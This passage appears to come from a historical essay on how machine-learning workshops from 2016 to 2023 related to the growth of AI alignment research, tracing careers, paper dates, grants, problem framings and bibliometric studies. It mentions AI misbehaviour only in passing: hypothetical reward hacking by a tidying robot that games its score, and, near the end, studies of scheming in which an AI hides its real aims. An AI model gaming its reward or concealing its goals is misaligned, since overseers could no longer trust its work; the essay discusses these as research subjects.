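Ease of use explains more of the pattern. Approval of single steps, automatic monitors and best-of-n sampling all fit into the way companies already train and run language models, and each preserves part of an older method. Shah and colleagues say they chose methods partly for this fit. Their plan is strong evidence of how one company made its choices, but weaker evidence about university researchers, who had no such training process to fit their methods into.

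## Did the workshops bring people and ideas into alignment, or were they already there?

Several people behind the alignment plans of the 2020s had organised or spoken at workshops years earlier. The workshops may have drawn them into alignment, or people who already worked on alignment may have set up workshops about it. Their careers and the dates of their papers help show which happened.

### Careers before and after the workshops

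The comparison covers 36 people in three groups: the organisers and main speakers of Aligned Artificial Intelligence in 2017, the organisers of Imitation, Intent, and Interaction (I3) in 2019, and the organisers of Human in the Loop Learning (HILL) from 2019 to 2021. The programme for the 2017 workshop, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues arranged in Long Beach, doesn't clearly separate invited speakers from the rest, so its main speakers here are the six people who gave half-hour talks.

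A person counts as already in alignment if alignment was one of their main research subjects before the workshop, and as a later entrant if it became one afterwards. The evidence for earlier work comes from programmes, grant records and organisers' biographies, and for later work from published papers and well-known appointments, nearly all from before 2026.

| Group | People | Already in alignment | Entered later | Robotics or other machine learning |
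|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence, 2017 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| I3, 2019 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| HILL, 2019–2021 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 36 | 8 | 2 | 26 |

The last column includes, by default, everyone without clear evidence of a move into alignment. That evidence is thinnest for the HILL organisers, so the count of two later entrants is a minimum. The numbers are small, so one or two judgement calls matter. David Krueger counts as already in alignment because of his 2016 poster on the cost of human feedback, though he had also published on how neural networks learn. Adrian Weller, the only HILL organiser counted as already in alignment, had helped to run three safety workshops but worked on much else.

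The first group shows the pattern most clearly.

| Person | Before December 2017 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Runs an alignment research group at MIT |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Safety research agenda, robustness | Co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave (2024) |
| Anca Dragan | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, robotics | Google DeepMind's safety plan (2025) |
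| David Krueger | Neural networks, cost of human feedback | Research on gradual loss of human influence to AI (2025) |
| David Duvenaud | Probabilistic machine learning | The same research as Krueger (2025) |
| Paul Christiano | Human oversight, safety research agenda | Head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (2024) |
| Owain Evans | Inferring preferences from biased behaviour | Research on how narrow training can make a model misbehave widely (2025) |
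| Jan Leike | Reward learning and its incentives | Joined Anthropic to work on alignment (2024) |
| Gillian Hadfield | Law and economics | Alignment and AI governance |
| Satinder Singh | Reinforcement learning | Automatic discovery of reinforcement learning algorithms (2025) |
| Ian Goodfellow | Generative adversarial networks, adversarial examples | A simulator for nuclear fusion research (2024) |

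Seven of the eleven were working on alignment before they came to Long Beach, as one would expect, because organisers of an alignment workshop look for speakers who study it. Krueger later co-wrote Leike's 2018 agenda on reward modelling, but the workshop can't have introduced them, because they had written a paper with Evans the year before it took place.

Duvenaud is the person the workshops are most likely to have drawn into alignment. He helped to organise the Barcelona and Long Beach meetings while working mainly on other subjects. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he and Krueger wrote with others in 2025, argues that people could lose control of their economies and governments step by step as AI takes over their roles. However, he took up alignment as a main subject around 2023, about six years after the Long Beach meeting, when many other researchers were doing the same because of language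 models, so his move could easily have had other causes.

Hadfield's talk was based on a paper about incomplete contracts that she wrote with Hadfield-Menell, one of the workshop's organisers. The workshop gave their work an audience, but they had evidently begun it before then.

Judging by their best-known work, none of the seven I3 organisers made alignment a main subject. Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn co-founded a robotics company, Physical Intelligence, in 2024. But some of the organisers had touched on alignment before 2019. Krakovna included a paper by Finn, Justin Fu, Levine and others in her account of NIPS 2016 because it dealt with scalable oversight. Finn had also written the GAN paper with Christiano.

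Several also contributed afterwards. Siddharth Reddy and Levine wrote a paper with Leike and Dragan in December 2019 about learning a person's goals from her judgements of imagined behaviour. Finn co-wrote the 2023 paper on direct preference optimization. He He and Steinhardt co-wrote the 2024 study in which human feedback made a language model better at persuading people of wrong answers.

Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher and HILL organiser, was an author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*. So were Hadfield, Krueger and Dragan. If one later paper were enough to count as entering alignment, the number of later entrants would rise from two to at least seven. This looser rule would mostly measure how far the subject had spread by then. We can learn little from it about the workshops' effect, because there is no comparison group of similar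 researchers who didn't take part.

### Which came first, the paper or the workshop?

An idea that was already public before a workshop cannot have originated there. The table compares the dates of four pieces of work.

| Work | First posted online | Workshop | Formal publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between GANs and inverse reinforcement learning | 11 November 2016 | December 2016 | None |
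| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | Talk on the subject, 9 December 2017 | NIPS main track, December 2017 |
| Active inverse reward design | 9 September 2018 | 14 July 2018 | None |
| Overcooked study | October 2019 | 15 June 2019 | NeurIPS main track, December 2019 |

Finn and colleagues made the GAN paper public, with its derivation complete, about four weeks before the workshop on adversarial training. They thanked Goodfellow, who had invented GANs, and Joan Bruna for discussions. Any help from those discussions came before the workshop.

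Christiano and his co-authors had published their preference method almost six months before he spoke in Long Beach. They thanked nine people for reading drafts, including Evans and Viktoriya Krakovna. They also thanked OpenAI and DeepMind for "supporting and encouraging this collaboration", but did not thank any workshop.

They cited the workshop poster on the cost of human feedback, but this doesn't show that the workshop brought the idea into alignment. Leike was an author of both papers, so he could have brought it himself.

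The dates are less clear for the Overcooked study. Carroll, Shah and colleagues posted *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) four months after the Imitation, Intent, and Interaction (I3) workshop. I3's list of accepted papers links to a PDF of each one, so people outside the group may well have first been able to read the study there. However, NeurIPS had stopped taking main-track submissions on 23 May, more than three weeks before I3, so Carroll and colleagues must have submitted a full paper before they presented at the workshop. Comments there could have improved the final version, but the experiment had already been run.

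Active inverse reward design is the only typical workshop paper of the four. CHAI recorded its presentation on 14 July 2018, eight weeks before the paper's general release. Adam Gleave's own website lists the workshop as its place of publication, so Mindermann and colleagues apparently never published it in a main track.

The paper also changed. Mindermann and colleagues called the method "a promising direction" in the workshop abstract. In the later version, revised in November 2019, they wrote that it substantially outperformed the original inverse reward design. They also emphasised a result about rewards that depend on combinations of features, which was not in the workshop abstract.

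Suppose the owner of the tidying robot doesn't mind a blanket on the sofa or a wet dog in the room, but objects strongly to both together. A linear reward function, which scores each feature separately and adds the scores, can't express this. Mindermann and colleagues asked their simulated designer only about linear functions, which are easy to understand, but let the program consider that the true reward might depend on hundreds of such combinations. The program still inferred the reward well enough to beat the original method. When they made it assume the true reward was linear, it became confident and made poor decisions.

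The paper did develop between the workshop and a later version, but it is still unclear why. The team had 16 months to continue the work, all four authors were at Berkeley, and the paper has no acknowledgements.

A missing acknowledgement is weak evidence that a workshop had no influence in any of these cases, because researchers normally thank people and funders rather than meetings. The clearest credit to a workshop comes from a funder, Open Philanthropy, which judged in its review of a 2015 grant that Steinhardt's ICML workshop of June 2016 had been "beneficial for field building". Open Philanthropy did not describe the benefit, and it disclosed that Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers.

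Gleave's emphasis is different in *AGI Safety*, a talk about how the field has changed since 2016. He says that theoretical problems had become more concrete, the leading AI developers had started safety teams, and interest had grown among academic researchers. Workshops could be part of that academic interest, but he does not single them out in the talk, although he had presented two papers at one himself.

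### Other ways into alignment

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began funding this research before the first workshop. According to *Future of Life Institute grant*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation after an FLI conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and FLI invited proposals for $6 million of it. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* records $6.5 million for 37 researchers in the first round.

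Three of the grants went to people who later shaped the workshops' subject:

- Stuart Russell's was for $342,727. In the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, he proposed to build AI systems that learn what people want by observing them.
- Evans's was for $227,212. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, reproduces his plan to infer people's preferences without assuming that they always plan and act optimally.
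- Christiano's was for $50,000, and the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) gives his summary. He wanted a system to do what its human operator would have done if she had been involved.

Christiano's proposal is close to the later idea of a reward model. The tidying robot would predict what its owner would tell it to do with the jigsaw, so it wouldn't need to ask her each time. Christiano warned that the robot might predict wrongly, and that some tasks might be too complex for the owner to judge without help. The second problem became known as scalable oversight, and he was studying it with a grant from 2015, a year before the first safety workshop.

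The three grants total $619,939, about 45 times as much as the four workshop grants combined that Open Philanthropy published for the years up to 2021. Evans's CV (2020) lists a second FLI grant of $225,000 for 2018 to 2021, again with Andreas Stuhlmüller, for work on extending human judgement to harder problems.

One of the papers at The Future of Interactive Machine Learning came from this funding. Abel and colleagues, who showed how a person could block an agent's dangerous actions, acknowledged FLI grant 2015-144846 and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. David Abel was at Brown University, where the workshop's co-organiser Michael Littman taught. His co-authors Evans, Stuhlmüller and John Salvatier came from the alignment side. The paper therefore joined the two communities, but the collaboration must have begun before it was submitted. The team also thanked James MacGlashan, who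 was developing his own method of learning from live feedback, so the communities were also in contact outside the meeting.

The grants and the workshops overlap as explanations, because FLI money helped to pay for the first safety workshop. Open Philanthropy, which had added $1,186,000 to the programme, reported that its grant supported Steinhardt's meeting. FLI counted workshops among the results of its research grants, listing 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that its grantees had organised or attended.

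It is also uncertain how much difference the grants made. Open Philanthropy thought that eight of them went to people or organisations who would probably have pursued similar projects anyway. It had become more worried about researchers describing their existing work as safety research to get funding. The same doubt applies to workshops, where a paper needed even less adjustment to fit the call for papers.

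FLI brought many of its researchers together at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, a month after the Barcelona workshop and eleven months before the one in Long Beach. Krakovna's *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* grouped their work by problem. The group on learning values from human feedback included Russell on teaching by demonstration, Evans on human biases, and Christiano on reducing the amount of feedback a system needs. Evans and Christiano spoke on much the same subjects in Long Beach.

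Percy Liang, Tom Dietterich and Weller, three of the six organisers of the first safety workshop, were also on her list. So was Brian Ziebart, who invented maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and discussed how to predict cautiously in unfamiliar conditions. He was therefore in contact with the safety researchers two years before he had a paper on predicting people's intentions at I3, a workshop on human intent.

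At an FLI meeting, Liang presented joint work with Steinhardt and Fereshte Khani on programs that answer "don't know" when several equally good models disagree. The slides, *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning* (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2016), are dated 5 January 2016, which would put them before the first safety workshop. The year is probably a mistake for 2017, because Liang labelled the two results with conferences from later in 2016, and Krakovna reported a similar talk by him at Asilomar. The talk is still evidence that FLI's meetings and the reliability workshops shared people and subjects.

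The Future of Life Institute also held a meeting on value alignment in Long Beach in 2017, so the NIPS workshop was not the only place in the city to discuss the subject. The participants' biographies in the institute's *The Ethics of Value Alignment 2017* (2017) include the philosopher Susan Anderson, who worked on machine ethics.

Berkeley offered a more permanent setting in CHAI, which Russell opened in August 2016 with about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. Dragan was a senior researcher there and Hadfield-Menell a doctoral student. CHAI (2017) presented inverse reward design as joint work with an OpenAI researcher. Two of the four works in the dating table, active inverse reward design and the Overcooked study, came largely from CHAI members.

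Berkeley's roboticists and alignment researchers worked close to each other. Levine and Dragan both supervised Reddy, according to his biography for the Imitation, Intent, and Interaction (I3) workshop. He could therefore discuss robot learning with Levine and alignment with Dragan year-round, while a workshop offered such contact for a day.

CHAI also attracted people from elsewhere. Andrew Critch had helped to organise the first safety workshop while at MIRI. By June 2020 he was at CHAI, and he and Krueger, who was then in Montreal, published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long report on how technical research could reduce the risk of human extinction and which principles should direct that research. Both had organised safety workshops, but never the same one.

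OpenAI and DeepMind developed the preference method together, and their collaboration also grew from earlier contacts. Dario Amodei, one of the method's authors, had written *Concrete Problems* with Christiano. In 2015 he also joined the panel that reviewed FLI grant proposals. Open Philanthropy recalled that he argued for eleven proposals to go forward. Ten did, and four received money.

Christiano had meanwhile been developing his ideas publicly online. MIRI's agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) cited an essay he had written the previous year. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) offered independent researchers about $120,000 to be awarded at his discretion, at $10,000 a month for up to a year or sometimes longer. Initial applications had to be less than a page. Someone without a university or company post could enter the field this way without attending NIPS.

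### Incubation, display and separate traditions

The evidence that an idea developed at a workshop is strongest for active inverse reward design. It is weaker for the poster on the cost of feedback, because Leike also co-wrote the paper that cited it. Among the people, Duvenaud may be a similar case. In all three cases, the workshop came at the right time to have had an effect, but nobody involved has said on record that it did.

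Most of the other alignment work was presented at the workshops rather than started there. Christiano's preference method and the Overcooked study were finished or nearly finished by then, and most of the Long Beach speakers were already established in the field. Presenting the work could still be useful. A student who came to Long Beach to learn about adversarial examples from Goodfellow could have stayed to hear Christiano on human feedback. Open Philanthropy probably had this kind of exposure in mind when it praised the ICML workshop, but neither the programmes nor its review contains an example of someone who changed subject as a result.

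The GAN paper was also presented, but to specialists in adversarial training. It is better evidence that methods moved between fields than that anyone moved into alignment.

I3 and HILL mostly belong to research traditions with their own history, in which researchers were already meeting for reasons other than alignment. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had presented work on human feedback at an ICML workshop on imitation learning in 2011, and Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz surveyed learning from preferences at a European workshop in 2013. Levine had helped to organise nine workshops and symposia before I3. Finn had co-organised one on learning for action and interaction at NIPS in 2016, the same conference as the Barcelona safety meeting.

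HILL again invited work on computer vision, robotics and human–computer interaction in the call for its next meeting, at NeurIPS 2022, using much the same words as in 2020. The InstructGPT paper was in the main track of the same conference.

The traditions later met through particular researchers. Sebastian Farquhar, who led the 2025 work on approving an agent's steps one at a time, had a paper at HILL in 2021. But he had written about existential risk before HILL began, so the workshop did not introduce him to the subject. Gokul Swamy, Sanjiban Choudhury and Andrew Bagnell are a better example of a separate tradition joining alignment late. The ICML programme lists them together at HILL in 2021, when they were working on imitation learning. Four years later they used that background to explain why a separate reward model helps to train language models. By then the models were in wide use,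 and that question was itself a reason to move into alignment.

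## How did the workshop format shape the way problems were described?

Organisers had to describe their subject in a way that would persuade a conference to host their workshop, and researchers had to explain their work to people who mostly studied something else. Both pressures could change how they stated a problem, even when the idea came from elsewhere. A workshop on safe machine learning at ICLR in 2019 is the best case to examine, because one of its organisers published counts of the papers and a summary of the discussions.

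### Three kinds of safety problem

The workshop met in New Orleans on 6 May 2019. Its organisers took their three categories from a 2018 article by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* gives the definitions and topics:

- **Specification** means defining the purpose of the system. The topics were reward hacking, side effects and fairness.
- **Robustness** means designing the system to withstand disturbances. The topics were adaptation to change, verification, worst-case performance and safe exploration.
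- **Assurance** means monitoring, understanding and controlling the system before and during its use. The topics were interpretability, monitoring, privacy and whether people can interrupt the system.

A tidying robot has a specification problem if it empties the bookshelf to earn points for picking up books. It has a robustness problem if its reward is right but it mistakes a sleeping cat for a cushion in poor light. It has an assurance problem if its owner can't tell what it is about to do or can't stop it.

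The organisers wanted to bring together people who worked on the faults of current systems and people who worried about much more capable ones. The categories helped because they sort problems by what goes wrong rather than by how powerful the machine is. Bias in hiring data and reward hacking by a future machine both count as specification problems, since in both cases the system pursues something people did not intend. The organisers expected many existing faults to get worse as systems became more advanced, for instance because a more capable system would be better at exploiting a badly written objective.

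The call for papers had no heading for learning what people want. Krakovna, who co-organised the workshop, added preference learning to the specification topics in her later report, which also shows what researchers submitted.

| Subject | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety or value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
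| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |
| Total | 35 |

Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) were a very popular subject at the time. They made up half of the submissions on near-term safety and 14 of the 30 near-term papers accepted, so the reviewers hardly changed the balance. The organisers had more control over the talks and arranged one invited and one contributed talk for each category. Both specification talks were about alignment. Hadfield-Menell spoke on value alignment as inverse reinforcement learning, and Krueger on hidden incentives. Alignment was the subject of a third of the talks, compared with a seventh of the papers.

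The five long-term papers did not fit a single category. Krueger's paper and Carey's on quantilisation were about faulty objectives. Vanessa Kosoy's was closer to robustness. Her algorithm hands some decisions to an adviser to avoid traps, which are states that do lasting damage to an agent's performance. Kenton and colleagues trained agents in a few small grid worlds and tested whether they avoided catastrophes in new ones. Combining several models and using a classifier to block dangerous actions both helped. Clark and Hadfield's paper fit none of the three categories. It proposed requiring AI developers to buy regulatory services from private firms overseen by government.

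### Reward hacking as an adversarial example

About 100 people attended. In a panel on how areas of safety might overlap, participants suggested that work on adversarial examples could help with value alignment, because an agent that games its reward is in effect finding adversarial examples for its reward function.

The two problems look alike when written as searches. An attacker starts with a picture x and looks for a small change d:

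choose d to maximise error(x + d), with the size of d at most ε

A reinforcement learning agent looks for the behaviour b with the highest stated reward R:

choose b to maximise R(b)

Suppose a reward model scores photographs of a living room for tidiness, from 0 to 10. An attacker might alter a few pixels in a photograph of a messy room so that it scores 9. A robot might get the same score by throwing a blanket over the mess. Both have found an input that the model scores wrongly. Adversarial training addresses the first problem by training a model on the inputs that fooled it. Christiano and colleagues did something comparable for the second in 2017, when they kept asking people to compare examples of an agent's latest behaviour.

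Krakovna also reported a warning from the discussion that some methods for near-term problems might be too narrow to help with value alignment. One reason may be that a defence against changes within the limit ε would not help with the blanket, which changes a large part of the picture. Goodfellow, the invited speaker on robustness, encouraged researchers to consider attacks that go beyond small changes.

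Comparing reward hacking to adversarial examples made it easier to explain to the largest group of authors at the workshop, but the comparison left out the question of how a person conveys what she wants. Researchers who study adversarial examples usually know the right answer, because a picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda after someone alters a few pixels. In value alignment, often nobody has managed to write down the right score.

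A second panel recommended research priorities, including more realistic attacks, better cybersecurity, and more help from social scientists in defining fairness. For value alignment, the panellists wanted more complex test environments. Their example was an agent that has to build new structures in Minecraft without touching the existing ones, which would test for side effects.

### What conferences ask of organisers

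Safe ML had a broad call for submissions, and conferences give workshop organisers reasons to write one. For its 2019 meeting, ICLR asked organisers to predict attendance and explain why their topic mattered to the ICLR community. By 2023, ICLR wanted workshops that would attract roughly 1 to 10 per cent of conference attendees, and ICML wanted subjects relevant to a "significant fraction" of its community. The *Workshop organization guide*, for organisers in machine learning and robotics, recommends stressing the benefit to many attendees, "not only some pre-existing community you care about".

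A workshop on value alignment alone might have struggled to meet such a standard in 2019. However, the organisers of Safe ML also wanted to join near-term and long-term research for its own sake, so they might have issued an equally broad call without the conference's requirements. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues report in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* that many past proposals seemed too broad and only a few too narrow. The effect of Safe ML's broad call is better documented than its cause. The workshop invited work on eleven topics, and one popular subject took 40 per cent of the places.

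Organisers also have to apply again every year. In its 2019 call for workshops, NeurIPS said that belonging to an existing series would neither help nor hurt a proposal. Organisers had to explain what made their workshop "enticingly different" from the hundreds of earlier ones, and NeurIPS expected a series to bring in new organisers. According to the *Workshop organization guide*, the second-largest NeurIPS workshop, on Bayesian deep learning, lost its place in 2020 because the chairs thought it too similar to the 2019 meeting.

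The subject of a workshop series may drift because its organisers have to apply each year. The organisers of Human in the Loop Learning (HILL) announced a special feature in 2021 and a different one in 2022, and Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild became Aligned Artificial Intelligence in 2017. But none of these organisers has said that a selection rule influenced the wording, and they may simply have become interested in something new.

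Selection rules may also have contributed to the division between workshops on intent and workshops on safety. In 2019, NeurIPS would accept only one of several strong proposals on similar topics. Organisers of safety and imitation-learning workshops therefore had a reason to emphasise their differences, even if they used the same methods, though there is no direct evidence that the rule led them to do so. The separation itself is well documented, for example in the two Barcelona workshops of 2016. At ICLR in 2019, AI for Social Good met in Room R5 while Safe ML met in Room R6. Researchers who studied fairness had to choose between them, which might help to explain why Safe ML had only two papers on the subject.

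Safe ML's papers were non-archival, and the organisers recommended four pages but allowed up to eight. Short, non-archival papers may encourage researchers to describe problems they cannot yet solve. Clark and Hadfield's proposal for regulation, for example, would have been unusual in the main track of a machine learning conference. But this is only one example, and researchers could also post such proposals online without a workshop. Non-archival publication has had a clearer effect on later accounts of the field, because researchers who count publications usually search databases and proceedings that omit these papers.

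### Safety engineering at AAAI

Another series, SafeAI, started the same year under quite different rules. Its first workshop met in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, at the AI conference AAAI. The five organisers came from three universities, a French research institute and the defence company Lockheed Martin. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, worked at Cambridge's CSER, which had co-sponsored the Barcelona safety workshop.

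SafeAI's organisers described safety as a design principle and wanted to look at AI and safety engineering together. Their topics included certification, liability, standards and the monitoring of systems in use. They also listed corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction), reward hacking, scalable oversight and the safety of artificial general intelligence. Like the organisers of Safe ML, they wanted to connect short-term and long-term issues.

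A safety engineer would define the homes a household robot may work in, list the possible accidents, and collect evidence that each is unlikely enough. This evidence goes into an assurance case, much like the safety cases that UK AISI sketches. A researcher on reward learning would instead ask how the robot could learn what its owner wants, even in a home that nobody had anticipated. A good assurance case can limit the damage from a badly specified reward, but it depends on someone knowing what counts as an accident.

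The papers leaned towards engineering. CSER lists 22 at the first meeting, including work on crash prediction for self-driving cars, attacks on neural networks, and how to state requirements for machine learning. Peter Eckersley, who had presented a poster at Aligned Artificial Intelligence, addressed value alignment in an invited talk on why an advanced AI should not have a single utility function, or one numerical measure of everything it is trying to achieve. Goodfellow spoke on adversarial robustness, as he did at Safe ML that May. The *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)*, edited by Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, lists five sessions, including one on assurance cases but none on value alignment.

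SafeAI's subject changed very little. The organisers listed eight guiding questions in 2019 and reused them almost word for word in 2021 and 2023. New organisers joined and the meeting moved online during the pandemic, but the workshop did not need a new theme each time. The contrast with HILL is only weak evidence that yearly competition at NeurIPS and ICML encourages new descriptions. Safety engineers may also prefer stable categories for professional reasons.

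The reviewing was somewhat stricter than at a typical machine learning workshop.

| Meeting | Submissions | Full papers | Posters | Share accepted as full papers | Share accepted in any form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAI 2021 | 44 | 13 | 11 | 29.5% | 56.8% |
| SafeAI 2023 | 48 | 17 | 11 | 35% | 58% |

Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) give the 2021 figures in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*. They also accepted one talk. At least two people reviewed each paper, and at the meeting a discussant criticised the papers in each session before a general debate. The programme committee included people from Airbus, Renault, Intel and Nvidia, as well as Krakovna and Stuart Russell, so alignment researchers helped judge the work.

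*The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a meeting where alignment was more prominent. Russell joined a panel on alignment and artificial general intelligence and co-wrote a paper about learning a reward from several teachers. Most of the other papers were about robustness, uncertainty and assurance.

SafeAI published proceedings, although authors could opt out. For the 2020 meeting, its organisers welcomed papers that AAAI had rejected and invited authors to include the reviews. A rejected paper could therefore enter the permanent record, while an alignment paper from Safe ML might exist only as a file on the workshop's website. The academic database Scopus lists *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2020)*, a summary by Huang, Castillo-Effen and colleagues (2020). Many of the same people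 ran a sister series, AISafety, at the IJCAI conference, and the computer science bibliography dblp lists its proceedings for 2021 and 2022.

### The venues after 2021

Safety and human feedback still had separate workshops at NeurIPS in 2022. The organisers of the ML Safety workshop believed theirs was the first at a leading machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers uses of machine learning such as defending computer networks. Three of these categories are close to those of 2019, though one was now called alignment.

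According to the announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, the organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, more than seven times the total of the four earlier workshop grants from Open Philanthropy. Half was for the best papers, and half was for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about it. The second half was the most direct attempt at any of these workshops to influence how researchers described their work. A prize can't show whether authors changed their research or just added a few paragraphs.

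HILL moved from ICML to NeurIPS that year. According to NeurIPS's page for the workshop, it received more than 120 submissions and accepted 64 papers, nearly twice as many as Safe ML had accepted in 2019. Its special feature was collaboration between people and learning machines. Its eight topics did not include safety or alignment, although one speaker, Cynthia Rudin, had given Safe ML's invited talk on interpretability. The organisers also planned to recommend good papers to a journal, which gave some authors a route to formal publication.

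The success of language models changed how people introduced workshops on feedback. *The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning*, an ICML workshop held in Honolulu in July 2023, cited the training of language models on human feedback as a recent success. Its organisers wanted to connect communities that already used preferences, and they listed topics ranging from robotics and recommender systems to marketing and voting theory, but not alignment or safety. The programme includes papers by Knox, Stone and Dragan, and by Rafailov, who introduced direct preference optimization that year.

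The ICML talk *Aligning Robots with Human Preferences* described matching a robot's objectives to human preferences as a key challenge in robot learning. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their colleagues had proposed a robotics workshop on much the same problem in 2018 without using the word "alignment". By 2023 roboticists were familiar with the word, probably because of language models rather than any workshop. The day after the talk, another ICML workshop, announced in Bobu's *CfP to ICML2023 Workshop on Interactive Learning with Implicit Human Feedback* (2023), covered the information that people give without meaning to.

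Some alignment researchers also set up meetings outside the conferences' control. FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded by Adam Gleave, has held its own alignment workshops since 2023. It scheduled some of them just before a large conference in the same city, including NeurIPS in New Orleans in 2023 and ICML in Vienna in 2024. Organisers of such meetings can keep the same subject every year without having to convince a conference that it will attract many people. They can also choose whom to admit, so researchers who came for another subject are less likely to drop in.

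The conferences still host both subjects, usually under different titles. ICML's 2026 workshops included one on technical AI governance, one on the safety and security of AI agents, and one on reinforcement learning from "world feedback". NeurIPS workshops are further apart this year than ever, with 48 assigned to Sydney, 28 to Paris and 26 to Atlanta, so many participants will be on different continents.

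### What studies of the field measure

In 2023 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had formed an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, such as the prize for discussing existential risk at NeurIPS. Conference workshops are not one of the four, which suggests that Ahmed and colleagues did not see them as central to the community. The study is qualitative, so it does not measure how closed the community is.

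Other teams counted papers, but they disagreed about which papers are about safety.

| Study | Material | What counts as safety | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 383 papers, mostly from two databases | Broad: includes robustness to noise and attacks | Online forums and most preprints |
| Roytburg and Miller, 2025 | 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences | Keywords, then a language model's judgement | Preprints and non-archival workshops |
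| Silva, 2026 | 69,290 main-track papers from 10 conferences | Narrow: highly capable systems and catastrophic risk | All workshops |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, wanted to know whether safety research is mainly about existential risk. In November 2023 they searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, then kept 383 after reading and filtering the collection.

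Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, followed by a lack of monitoring, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes research on corrigibility. They concluded that safety research covers a wide range of practical concerns and continues older engineering traditions. That conclusion is reasonable for formally published work, but their method made it more likely. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, and, as they acknowledge, the databases contain little of the discussion on web forums.

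Their categories also show how a classification can hide human intent. They placed the InstructGPT paper and a paper on imitation through inverse reinforcement learning under "lack of control enforcement". The examples under "system misspecification" are about removing data from trained models and retraining them quickly. The organisers of Safe ML would probably have put the first two papers under specification, since both are about giving a system the right purpose.

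Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) used Safe ML's categories outside the workshop, in *AI safety*, to organise a count of publications up to 2019. They credited the original DeepMind article, so they may not have learned of the categories through the workshop. They found rapid growth since 2015, driven mostly by interpretability, with far fewer papers on reward hacking. They also noted that a good deal of interesting work appeared only in preprints or on blogs, which made ideas harder to share and easier to reinvent.

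Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate safety research is from research on present harms such as discrimination. They started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, filtered them with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 45 per cent matched only safety keywords, 46 per cent only ethics keywords, and 9 per cent both.

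Roytburg and Miller then drew a network in which a line connects any two people who have written a paper together. Homophily, the share of lines that join people from the same camp, was 83.1 per cent. This was significantly higher than when they shuffled the labels or rewired the network at random. Just 5 per cent of papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 90.7 per cent.

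This is good evidence that few collaborations cross the divide, but weaker evidence that individual researchers stay on one side, because 51 per cent of the 4,564 people in the network, all of whom had at least two papers, had work that matched both sets of keywords. The study leaves out meetings like Safe ML, where fairness and reward hacking appeared under the same heading, so it can't show whether such meetings brought people closer.

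In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro found that safety rose from 0.5 per cent of main-track papers in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4 per cent in 2025 (nearly 1,300), overtaking ethics. They counted robustness and explanation for ordinary systems separately, under reliability, so by their definition most of the 35 papers at the Safe ML workshop would not be safety research. They object that the definition of safety that has become dominant is too narrow, because it treats racial discrimination as a separate and lesser problem. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers.

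### Too closed, or too fast for conferences?

These studies bear on a dispute about whether safety researchers have cut themselves off from the rest of science. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that funders and researchers live and work so close together that they may mistake groupthink for truth. The article quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims, with the flawed ape-language experiments of 50 years ago. They think a close-knit group that already expects dangerous AI may read too much into its results. Language researchers also complain that newcomers to interpretability avoid the established conferences and rediscover old methods.

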